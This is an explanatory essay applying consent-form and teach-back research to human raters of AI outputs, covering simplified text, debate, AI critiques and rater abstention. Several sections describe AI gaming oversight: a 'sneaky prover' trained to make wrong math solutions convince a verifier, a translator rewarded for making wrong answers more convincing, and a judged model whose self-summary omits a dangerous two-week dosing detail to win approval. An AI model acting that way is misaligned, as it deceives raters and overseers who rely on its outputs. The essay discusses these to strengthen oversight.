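Video and computer presentations did less well in the review. Their average gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Five of 16 produced a significant improvement, as did 3 of 6 extended discussions.

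### Fixed legal text and added video

Two trials published in 2026 also found little or no gain. Lord, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms*, gave parents at a Montreal children's hospital one of two forms for a made-up diabetes trial. Among those who read the whole form, 55.7% of the simplified group and 46.2% of the standard group reached the 75% pass mark. With only 135 readers, this difference could easily be due to chance. The average scores, which are more informative, were 17.87 and 17.75 out of 25, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of much more than one question either way.

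The simplified form was still hard to read. The English version required an 11th- or 12th-grade reading level, and 1,421 of its 4,459 words were Quebec's standard legal clauses for consent forms, which the researchers had to keep word for word. About half the parents had completed university, so they may have understood the standard form unusually well. Even so, more than half of each group failed the questions on basic topics such as side effects and alternative treatments.

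The table compares this form with the ones tested earlier.

| Simplified form | Words removed | Change in reading grade | Staff explained the study? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues, medium | 44% | 10.7 to 6.0 | No | 65.7% to 79.3% |
| Emanuel and colleagues, short | 81% | 10.7 to 5.3 | No | 65.7% to 69.3% |
| Grady and colleagues (randomization question) | 69% | 10.3 to 9.2 | Yes | 82.0% to 80.2% |
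| Lord and colleagues | 45% | Stayed at about 11–12 | No | 71.0% to 71.5% |

The two forms that became shorter but hardly easier to read produced no gain. The clearest gain came from a form that used much simpler language but kept more than half its words. These results suggest that rewriting sentences matters more than deleting them, but four comparisons can't prove a rule, particularly when the tests and readers differed.

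In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) tested whether videos help people understand consent material. They invited people to join a real study of heart health and randomly assigned 1,535 of them to get the text alone or with a video featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Between 84% and 87% of each group passed a comprehension test, with no significant difference between the groups.

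The researchers tested only people who had agreed to take part, so we don't know what the 42% who did not consent understood. Because 87% of the text-only group passed, the videos had little room to raise the pass rate. The finding still agrees with the earlier review and with Chan and colleagues' trial, in which people who watched a video scored about the same as people who read a form. A company that wants raters to understand its instructions therefore has little reason to start by turning the instructions into videos.

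### Text that fits the case

A rewrite can also help by replacing general statements with ones that apply to the reader's situation. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, Niyibizi, Speight and colleagues (2022) asked people recruited online to imagine deciding whether a relative with bleeding around the brain should join a trial of two standard treatments. The hospital's usual form contained general language about who pays if research injures a participant, which was misleading for this trial because neither treatment was experimental. One group read a version explaining that any injury costs would be handled as in ordinary care.

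The share of readers who understood this point rose from 25% to 51%. The rest of the form was identical, so the new wording must have caused the improvement. Almost half the readers still did not understand the point.

The equivalent for raters would be to replace a general manual with the few rules that apply to the item on the screen. In the drug comparison, this might be a single rule that safety and accuracy come before style.

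In a second experiment with different people, Niyibizi and colleagues simplified the page of key information at the front of the form and made its tone more positive. Understanding of randomization was 59%, compared with 44% for the earlier version. A third version added one line to the simplified page, saying that taking part involved no extra costs, and understanding in that group was 46%.

It is hard to see why a line about money would make randomization harder to understand. The line may have distracted people, or the 59% may have been partly luck. Either way, the writers could not have predicted the result by reading the page, so it makes sense to test each new version on readers before using it.

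### Forms written by language models

Language models can rewrite material cheaply enough to produce a separate version for every item. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) had a model from Mistral write the key information sections of consent forms for four studies. Eight evaluators compared these with the sections people had written. The model's versions scored 91% for "understandability" and the human versions 67%.

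This score comes from a checklist with items such as whether the section stated the study's purpose and listed its risks. The evaluators who filled it in included clinical researchers and physicians, and all were co-authors of the paper. No patients or other lay readers took a comprehension test, so despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether anyone understood the text. The researchers had also designed the model's instructions around the same checklist, which gave the model an advantage over the human writers. The model's perfect score for "actionability" came from a single item, whether the text explained how to give consent.

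The evaluators found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness, but with eight ratings of each kind of text, they could have missed a large one. The published averages imply that they marked the account of the risks as incomplete in three of the eight ratings of the model's version and five of the eight ratings of the human version. If a risk would have changed the reader's decision, an easy text that omits it is worse than a difficult one that includes it.

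### Training a model to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easy to check, instead of rewriting them afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems.

They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues then used a different method, which repeats these steps:

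1. They train a small model, called the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, called the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin another round with fresh copies of both models.

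The sneaky prover's role is to expose the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts any solution with neat headings, for example, the sneaky prover can put neat headings on wrong answers. The verifier sees those answers in the next round and learns to ignore the headings. After enough rounds, the helpful prover should be most convincing when its reasoning is easy to check.

Wen and colleagues did not use this safeguard when they trained a model on arguments that people found convincing. The training requires gold labels that show which solutions are wrong, so the method is hard to apply to questions that nobody can answer reliably.

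To define the reward, let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

- If v is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is v.
- If v is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −v.
- If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average therefore earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. This rule puts being convincing ahead of being right, which may partly explain why the method lowers accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved 80%.

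People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, many more of its solutions were correct than the original model's, but they were only about as easy to judge. The original model had learned from human-written math.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler in later rounds and people caught fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They suggest using such a model to help train AI critics. The model could also supply planted errors for testing raters, since its mistakes might resemble the ones raters miss more closely than errors invented by an expert.

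Encouragingly, solutions written for a small verifier model were also easier for people to judge, but this depended on the verifier's size. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Nobody knows what size of verifier best represents a human rater, and the answer may be different for a lawyer and a programmer. The models were also weak and the problems easy by current standards, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different today.

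### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* is trained only to find the right answer. A *translator* rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. As in the original method, a sneaky version of the translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing.

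Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may account for part of the gap. They did not test the translations on people, so the experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy but not that it helps human readers.

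The translator is called "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. It does not have to reproduce the solver's reasoning, so a rater who checks the translation may be checking an argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. A valid argument still proves the answer correct, whoever wrote it, but the rater may not be able to use it to judge whether the solver's method will work on the next question.

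A more serious difficulty arises when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator must still keep the solver's answer, and in the theoretical version of the game, its reward is higher if it makes that answer more convincing. Kim and Lee prove that this does no harm in equilibrium, when the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but a human rater is not that reliable.

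The training they actually used reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses reward in proportion to how convincing it is. A less convincing translation gets a fixed penalty, which is larger than the most it could lose by being convincing. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

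### When the judged model writes its own summary

A company could go further and ask the model to summarize its own output for the rater. The rater could still open the full output, but Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that people who get a short summary with a standard consent form routinely ignore the full form. Raters with a time limit would probably do the same and see only what the summary includes.

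In the made-up drug comparison, the model might summarize the dangerous first answer like this: "The user asks about combining X and Y. The answer says this is fine because they act on different parts of the body, and suggests taking Y with food." Everything in the summary is accurate and easy to read, but it leaves out that the user wants to take Y for two weeks. Even a rater who knows that only repeated doses are dangerous could therefore approve the answer.

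An omission like this can be accidental, but rewarding the model for approvals can make it more common, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. People who write consent forms may have a similar conflict of interest. In the first experiment by Niyibizi and colleagues, 94% of people who misunderstood both the purpose of the trial and how it assigned treatments were willing to enrol their relative, compared with 65% of those who understood both. This doesn't prove that misunderstanding made people more willing, since careless readers may also be quicker to say yes. But a writer who wanted to maximize enrolment would have little reason to correct these misunderstandings.

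Whether a summary helps depends on two things: how many errors are still visible in it, and how much easier it makes them to spot. Let k be the share of errors that remain visible in the summary, and let c be the share of those that the rater catches. Then:

share of all errors caught = k × c

Suppose a rater catches 40% of errors when reading full outputs and 70% of the errors that remain visible in summaries. Summaries then help only if they keep more than about 57% of errors visible (0.40/0.70). If 80% remain visible, the rater catches 56% of all errors. If only 40% do, the rater catches 28%, and false approvals rise from 60% to 72%, even though the rater finds the material easier and is better at spotting the mistakes it contains.

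A company can estimate k by planting errors in full outputs, having the model summarize those outputs, and asking an expert whether each error is still visible in the summary. It can estimate c by giving the summaries to raters. It should also summarize some sound outputs, because a bad summary can make a good answer look wrong.

Several precautions would make k higher, or at least limit the damage when it is low:

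- Someone other than the judged model should write the summary. A different AI model would do, as long as it earns nothing from approvals, though it may share some of the first model's blind spots.
- The summary should cover every essential on the list for that type of task. In the drug example, this means including how long the user wants to take Y.
- Each statement should link to the passage it summarizes, so that the rater can check a doubtful point without reading everything.
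- When a mistake could seriously hurt someone, raters should read the original wording of the essential parts, however good the summary is.

None of these precautions has been tested with the consent methods described here, so the company should randomly assign raters to full outputs, edited outputs or summaries and compare their approval rates for sound and wrong answers. It should not rely on which version raters prefer. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, 96% of short-form readers felt well informed, the same share as medium-form readers, but they scored 10 points lower.

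## Discussion, teach-back and repeated questions

Readers of the best form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Unlike a form, a person can ask questions to find out which points a reader has missed and explain those points again. Consent researchers have tested this in several ways, and some AI researchers hope that models can do part of the explaining.

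### Asking until the answers are right

*Teach-back* means asking people to explain something in their own words, correcting their mistakes, and asking again. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006), Sudore and colleagues used a version called "teach-to-goal" with 204 people aged 50 or over. These people were considering a trial of forms for recording their wishes about future medical care, and 40% of them had limited literacy. The procedure had four steps:

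1. A staff member read the person a consent form written at a sixth-grade level.
2. The staff member asked seven questions about the study.
3. If any answers were wrong, the staff member explained those points again.
4. The questions and explanations continued until the person got everything right.

*"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) reports results from a similar procedure, with nine questions and up to three attempts, among 129 older people in jail.

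| Share who had answered everything correctly | Sudore and colleagues | Ahalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After the first attempt | 28% | 45.7% |
| After the second attempt | 80% | 89.9% |
| By the end | 98% | 96.9% |

Of the people who failed the first time, 72% in the first study and 81% in the second passed on their next attempt, after one correction. In the first study, people with lower literacy needed more rounds, but nearly all of them eventually passed.

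The four people in jail who never passed had been ready to sign the form, and without the questions the researchers would have enrolled them. Later trials have kept the limit of three attempts. They include *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* (Sudore, Le and colleagues, 2015) and *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment* (Lum, Farro and colleagues, 2025), which uses just four questions.

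However, Ahalt and colleagues point out that turning people away may have left those with dementia underrepresented in the jail study. A company that excludes raters who fail a teach-back could have a similar problem with questions of taste, because people who struggle with pharmacology have equally valid preferences about tone. It makes sense to exclude them only from items where the answer depends on what they failed to understand.

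The final pass rates are high partly because the procedure repeats until people pass. Neither study had a comparison group, so randomized trials are needed to tell whether teach-back works better than letting people reread the form or giving them more time.

### Trials of conversations and quizzes

In the best-known trial of extra discussion, *Telephone-based nursing intervention improves the effectiveness of the informed consent process* (1996), Aaronson and colleagues studied 180 cancer patients whose doctors had invited them to join a clinical trial. All of them got written information and the usual explanation from their doctor. Half, chosen at random, also got a call from a cancer nurse. In interviews about a week later, the patients who got the call knew more about the risks, the alternatives, randomization and their right to withdraw, among other things. They were no more anxious than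 the others and no less likely to join.

The table compares this result with the other trials of discussions and quizzes in the review by Nishimura and colleagues.

| What the researchers added or changed | People | Score without it | Score with it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call from a cancer nurse | 180 | 66% | 83% | Yes |
| A uniform procedure in which physicians disclosed everything | 57 | 62% | 74% | Yes |
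| A discussion with study staff (UK parents) | 21 | 69% | 85% | Yes |
| A discussion with study staff (US parents) | 20 | 66% | 75% | No |
| Another conversation with the enrolling physician | 113 | 60% | 63% | No |
| A group discussion instead of individual counselling | 118 | 73% | 73% | No |
| Repeating a quiz up to three times after any wrong answer | 100 | 69% | 89% | Yes |
| Questions, with staff giving the answer before the patient replied | 24 | 57% | 68% | No |
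| Questions, with staff correcting the patient's reply | 32 | 57% | 67% | No |

More conversation doesn't reliably help. A nurse's call was associated with a gain of 17 points, but a second conversation with the physician with a gain of only 3. Perhaps patients ask a nurse things they wouldn't ask their doctor, or a second person explains things differently. These are guesses, because the trials involved different diseases and tests. A benefit from the group discussion was harder to show because the parents in the comparison group also talked to someone.

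The size of the average benefit is also unclear. Nishimura and colleagues' summary gives the gain from discussion as 0.53 standard deviations, which would place the average person who had a discussion above about 70% of those who did not. But their results section gives 1.03, which would place that person above about 85%. The smaller figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, which shows a gain of 0.66 in simulated studies and 2.06 in the one real study, because an average can't be lower than both. Either way, the average comes from only four trials. It is safe to conclude only that discussion often helps.

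The last two rows come from a trial by Eyler and colleagues among patients with schizophrenia, *A preliminary study of interactive questioning methods to assess and improve understanding* (2004). The trial found no significant effect on patients' understanding, appreciation or reasoning about the decision, but it had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points.

### Learning the material or learning the answers

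The largest gain in the table, 20 points, came from a 1983 trial in which Taub and colleagues repeated a quiz with elderly volunteers. Someone who takes the same quiz three times may learn the answers, so the gain could reflect memory more than understanding of the study.

Later tests give some support to this suspicion. According to Nishimura and colleagues, Taub's group also tested later recall and found no significant benefit from the repeated quiz. The trial of uniform disclosure found no lasting benefit either. In Eyler's trial, patients scored higher on understanding during the consent process than just after it, so they may already have forgotten some of what they had said correctly.

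Other results are more encouraging. In *Corrected feedback*, Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2010) quizzed 135 offenders with drug problems two weeks after they joined a study, and again after one, two and three months. Those whose mistakes the researchers corrected remembered significantly more than the rest. Both groups took the same number of quizzes, so practice alone can't explain the difference, but memorizing the answers could if the questions stayed the same.

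The benefit may also have been small. *Achieving new levels of recall in consent to research* (2014), a later paper on the same method, describes the effects of both the method and paying people to remember as "modest and not clinically significant". In the payment trial, *Monetary Incentives Improve Recall of Research Consent Information* (Festinger, Marlowe and colleagues, 2009), people who could earn money recalled 65% of the consent information, and the others recalled 42%. Money can't make a form clearer, so some of the people who did badly without it could have done better. A rater's low score may likewise reflect a lack of effort, which more explaining won't fix.

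Remembering a consent form matters to a patient who has to decide months later whether to stay in a trial. Raters need to apply what they were taught to outputs they haven't seen, and none of these consent studies tested that.

Repeated attempts also give luck more chances. If a person has a chance g of passing by luck on each attempt, then:

chance of passing at least once in n attempts = 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

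Someone who guesses on the ten-question true-or-false test described earlier has a 17% chance of passing in one attempt and a 43% chance within three, if the questions are new each time. If the questions stay the same, the guesser can pass without luck, because learning that "true" was wrong reveals that "false" is right. Asking a different question on the same topic each time, as Beskow and Weinfurt did, avoids this, and open questions make guessing less likely to succeed.

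### A teach-back for the drug comparison

All three methods have fairly close equivalents for raters. Instead of the nurse's call, raters could have a short conversation with a subject expert who did not write the rating instructions. The repeated quiz resembles practice items with gold labels, where raters see the right answer after each attempt. In teach-back, raters would explain an output they have just judged, which can reveal mistakes that practice items miss.

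In the made-up drug comparison, a user who takes drug X every day wants to take drug Y for two weeks. Suppose a rater has correctly preferred the answer that warns against this. A trainer could then go through these steps:

1. *Ask for an explanation.* The trainer hides both answers and asks what Y would do to this user. The rater says that Y makes X wear off too soon, which would leave the user's heart unprotected.
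2. *Correct the specific mistake.* The trainer explains that Y does the opposite. It slows the body's removal of X, so each day's dose adds to what remains from earlier days, until the level becomes harmful. The trainer shows the rater where a reliable reference states this.
3. *Ask for the explanation again.* The rater now says that X builds up because the body can't clear it fast enough. This is right, but it could be an echo of what the trainer just said.
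4. *Ask about a new case.* The trainer describes a third answer, which tells the user to take both drugs and an extra tablet of X each day "to keep its effect up". Is this safer or more dangerous than the first answer? A rater who has understood will call it more dangerous, because it adds to a level that is already too high.
5. *Check for excessive caution.* The trainer repeats the earlier test question about a single dose of Y, to make sure that the rater has not just learned to fear the combination.

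The rater's original choice was correct and would have been scored as a success against a gold label. But the rater had the effect of Y backwards and would probably have approved the third answer, which is the most dangerous of all. Step 4 reveals the misconception because a rater who holds it would give the opposite reply to one who understands Y. A question that both raters would answer the same way, such as whether the combination is dangerous, would not reveal it.

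If the rater fails on the third attempt, the company should send items of this type to someone else. It should also record the rating made before the conversation separately from any made afterwards, to see how much the conversation changed the rating. To check whether the lesson lasts, it could give the rater an item with the same kind of planted error a few weeks later, involving two other drugs.

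A company could use teach-back when raters start on a new type of task, and later for a random sample of their ratings, but not for a million comparisons. Sudore's results suggest that one correction is often enough, but those patients were learning a handful of facts about one study, and a rater who knows nothing about pharmacology may need a course in it.

Correcting raters also carries a risk that patients don't face in the same way. If a trainer who is wrong about a drug corrects 50 raters, all 50 will make the same mistake, and shared errors damage a reward model far more than scattered ones. The raters would also agree with each other more than before, so the training would look successful. Independent experts should therefore check the corrections as carefully as the questions.

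### Critiques written by AI models

Expert trainers are expensive, so developers would like AI models to provide some of the explanation. In one approach, a model writes a list of possible faults in each output, such as "This answer does not consider that the user will take Y for two weeks," and the rater sees the list alongside the output. Developers hope that checking a specific criticism takes less knowledge than finding the fault unaided.

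An invented example shows how much depends on that check. It uses the rater from the earlier section on testing, and 20% of all outputs are again wrong. A critic model correctly identifies the error in 70% of wrong outputs, but also invents an error in 30% of sound ones.

| How the rater uses the critiques | Sound outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
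|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Believes every critique and approves everything else | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Can tell real errors from invented ones | 90% | 18% | 5% |

In the last row, the rater catches the 70% of errors that the critic identifies, plus the usual 40% of the rest. In the middle row, ratings still improve because this critic is better than the rater, but the company could get the same ratings from the critic alone. It would also have no protection if the critic shared a blind spot with the model that wrote the output.

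A critique therefore reduces how much the rater must understand, but does not eliminate it. In the drug example, the rater no longer has to think of the two-week plan but still has to find out whether it matters.

### Debates between AI models

A critique gives only one side, whereas in a *debate*, two copies of an AI model defend opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one model left out the two-week plan, the other could improve its chances of winning by mentioning it.

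*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022 tests on reading tasks, debate often did not improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers had more success when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

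The most recent human experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and gave them questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, some had to say whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each person went through the following steps:

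1. They chose between a true and a false statement, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. They read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.
3. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

A comparison group had a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

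Accuracy rose significantly with a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. This group scored below 50% at first, and if some of them were unlucky guessers, guessing again would have moved their score towards 50% even without a debate. Two other groups also answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Across all three groups, with sizes worked out from the percentages, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is a more believable estimate, and still a useful gain for people who read at most 600 words on an unfamiliar subject.

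A final accuracy of 59% is low, however. After the usual correction for guessing, only about 17% of these people could tell which statement was true. The gap between 59% with a debate and 49% with an adviser could also be due to chance, because only about 80 people had the adviser.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned, which the consent trials mostly did not do. After the debate about supersonic policy, some people had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This should be easier for someone who had learned that commercial supersonic aircraft existed. Among those asked about the accident, 58.4% answered correctly, almost the same share as among those who answered the debated question. But the uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing.

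Some participants discussed their answers in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Unlike the cancer nurse, the people they talked to knew no more about the subject than they did. The researchers got better results by combining individual answers into group votes that gave more weight to confident people. These votes were right 65.3% of the time after a debate. A company that pays several raters for the same item should probably collect their answers separately instead of asking them to agree.

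Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Newer and more persuasive debaters could also make debate more or less helpful to human judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes having models work together to narrow their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can check, instead of trying to win. In the drug example, two models might agree that the answer depends on whether Y slows the removal of X when someone takes it for several days. A rater could look that up without following the rest of the argument. These points resemble the list of essentials that a rater has to understand, but the models would write them, so someone would still have to check that the models had not agreed to leave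 out something important.

### Explanations that only persuade

The single adviser's failure shows when an explanation improves judgment. As with planted errors, let s and f be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. If the adviser is right half the time, then:

accuracy = ½ × s + ½ × (1 − f) = 50% + (s − f)/2

An explanation that raises people's acceptance of right answers (s) and wrong answers (f) together leaves accuracy unchanged. If Carro and colleagues split their sessions evenly between right and wrong answers, an accuracy of 48.8% means that s − f was about −2.5 points, so people accepted the adviser's wrong answers about as often as its right ones.

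Explanations therefore help only if people respond differently to true ones than to false ones. An explanation can make this possible by pointing to something people can check, such as a passage in a reference work or a test they can run. If they can judge only how well it reads, it may make them more confident without making them more accurate. It can even do harm, as the more convincing arguments did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

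Confidence was fairly informative after a debate, where people had heard both sides. Of the judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgments in the same analysis. These confident judgments made up 27.6% of the total, so about 56% of the rest were correct. A company could use confidence to decide which ratings to check first, but it shouldn't skip the confident ones, since a quarter of the confident judgments in this analysis were wrong.

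The same reasoning applies to an AI tutor that conducts teach-backs. If the tutor is the model that wrote the output, it is in the adviser's position and may talk a rater out of a correct judgment. A different model with access to the gold label or a reliable reference would be safer. Even then, a company should plant errors in the outputs to test whether tutoring lowers false approvals.

### AI help and the understanding of code

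Developers who oversee coding agents can also ask the AI to explain its work, or let it do everything and learn nothing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects what developers learn about an unfamiliar programming library. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), they randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz. The engineers all knew Python but had never used the library, Trio, which helps a program handle several operations at once.

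In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI help scored 17% lower. The researchers found that using AI impaired participants' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Anthropic, the company behind the study, notes that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This fits the consent research, where people did better after a conversation in which they could ask about what they had missed. But the researchers did not tell engineers how to use the assistant, and those who ask conceptual questions may already be better learners. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it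 doesn't show how the two groups would have compared after months of practice.

A code reviewer can counteract this by refusing to accept an AI-written change until the developer who submitted it can explain it. This would adapt teach-back, with the developer as the learner and the reviewer asking the questions. It could prevent some of the approvals of poorly understood code that developers admitted to in Wu and colleagues' survey.

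A written explanation attached to the change would be weak evidence of understanding, since the AI could have written it too. Even a sincere explanation may not show understanding, as when the raters gave plausible reasons for choices they had never made. The reviewer would do better to ask for a prediction, such as what a function will return for an empty list or which existing feature would break without the new lines, and then run the code to check it.

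Predictions are a particularly good test for code because running the program gives the correct answer, so the reviewer doesn't need to know it in advance. An overseer could use the same method before approving an action. If an agent asks permission to delete old log files, the overseer first says which files should disappear, then has the system list the files the command would delete, without deleting anything. If a file appears on only one list, the overseer has reason to stop and find out why.

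## Handling outputs a rater cannot judge

In Sudore's and Ahalt's teach-back studies, 2–3% of people never got every answer right. Researchers normally turn such people away. A company has more choices with raters, because it can take away a single item instead of the whole job. It can let the rater abstain, give the item to an expert, split it into easier parts, or have a program check it.

### Turning people away after three attempts

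The PREPARE trial tested a website that helps older veterans plan their future medical care. Sudore and colleagues used a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level and excluded anyone who failed the teach-back three times. They also wanted to interview some of the people veterans had chosen to make medical decisions for them if necessary, and the same rule applied to these "surrogates".

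The rule protects people from joining a study they don't understand, but this trial posed little risk, since taking part mostly meant reading and answering questions. The rule may also exclude some of the people with limited literacy whom the website was meant to help. In the earlier study, people with lower literacy needed more rounds of teach-back, so they are presumably more likely to run out of attempts.

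The researchers made sure both groups had similar shares of people with limited health literacy. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how well the website works for people who were excluded from the trial. The teach-back was one of several filters, since the trial also excluded people with dementia, poor vision or limited English.

If only 2–3% of people fail, the bias is probably small. It could be much larger for raters, because their material is often harder. Excluding raters who fail would protect the model's users from bad ratings, but it could also change whose tastes the model learns.

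Suppose a company has 1,000 raters, of whom 200 speak English as a second language. It asks them all to choose the better of two answers that say the same thing, one plainly worded and one more technical. Among the 200, 80% prefer the plain answer, compared with 45% of the other 800. The plain answer wins with 160 + 360 = 520 votes, or 52%.

Now suppose the company first gives everyone a comprehension test in difficult English and excludes those who fail, who make up half of the 200 and a tenth of the 800. If the people who fail have the same tastes as the rest of their group, the plain answer gets 80 + 324 = 404 votes from the remaining 820 raters, or 49%, and loses. The test has removed many of the people who most wanted plain language, even though the raters were only being asked for a preference, which can't be wrong.

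The company could give more weight to the second-language speakers who passed, which in this example would bring the result back to 52%. But that works only because the example assumes that second-language speakers who passed have the same tastes as those who failed. Those who struggle with difficult English may want plain answers more than those who read it easily do. Weighting is therefore a poor substitute for excluding people only from the items they can't judge.

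### The rule for Gemini's raters

In December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models lost most of their freedom to skip tasks. Their old instructions were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. The new instructions were, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field.

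Contractors rating responses from Google's Gemini could no longer skip items because they lacked the expertise to judge them, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and truthfulness was one of the things they rated. Under the new rule, someone with no scientific background would have to rate a specialized question about cardiology. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better qualified. Contractors could still skip an item if a large part of it was missing, such as the prompt or the response, or if it contained harmful material that they needed to sign a special consent form to see.

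Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were asked to rate only the parts they understood.

The rule has some merit. A rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still notice that an answer contradicts itself or ignores half the question, and that information is lost if the rater skips the item. Raters may also skip items because they find them tedious. If the ratings are used only to measure performance, bad ones don't train the model directly, but they could still mislead the company about which version is more truthful.

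Google's statement did not explain what the company does with the rater's note. If it sets aside the rater's score for truthfulness and keeps the score for style, the rule works as a partial abstention. If it averages all the scores and ignores the notes, it counts guesses from raters who admitted they did not know. The rule became public only because a journalist saw internal documents, so it is hard to know whether Google still uses it or what other large developers tell their raters.

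### What guesses do to 1,000 ratings

Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a gold label. The rater understands 600 pairs and judges them all correctly. The table shows four ways of handling the other 400. In the second row, the rater chooses the longer answer, which is the worse one in 70% of these pairs.

| What happens to the 400 pairs | Labels collected | Correct labels | Share correct |
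|---|---|---|---|
| The rater flips a coin | 1,000 | 600 + 200 = 800 | 80% |
| The rater picks the longer answer | 1,000 | 600 + 120 = 720 | 72% |
| The rater abstains | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| An expert who is right 90% of the time takes over | 1,000 | 600 + 360 = 960 | 96% |

The coin's 200 errors favor no particular sort of answer. The preference for length lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, and all 280 of the resulting errors favor the longer answer. Shared errors of this kind can lead a reward model to score worse outputs higher.

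Abstention avoids both kinds of error but leaves the hardest pairs unlabeled. A reward model still scores any output, including kinds that no rater has judged. If longer answers were usually better among the 600 easy pairs, the reward model may also score longer answers higher on the hard ones. A developer who relies on abstention therefore still needs some trustworthy labels on difficult items, at least to check how the reward model behaves on them.

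Raters also don't always know when to abstain. In the consent studies, people's sense of how well they had understood was only loosely related to their actual understanding. Suppose the rater who favors length abstains on only half of the 400 hard pairs, and also on 60 of the easy ones. The rater then labels 540 easy pairs correctly, and gets 60 hard pairs right and 140 wrong, so 600 of 740 labels (81%) are correct. This is better than the 72% without abstention, but the remaining errors all still favor length.

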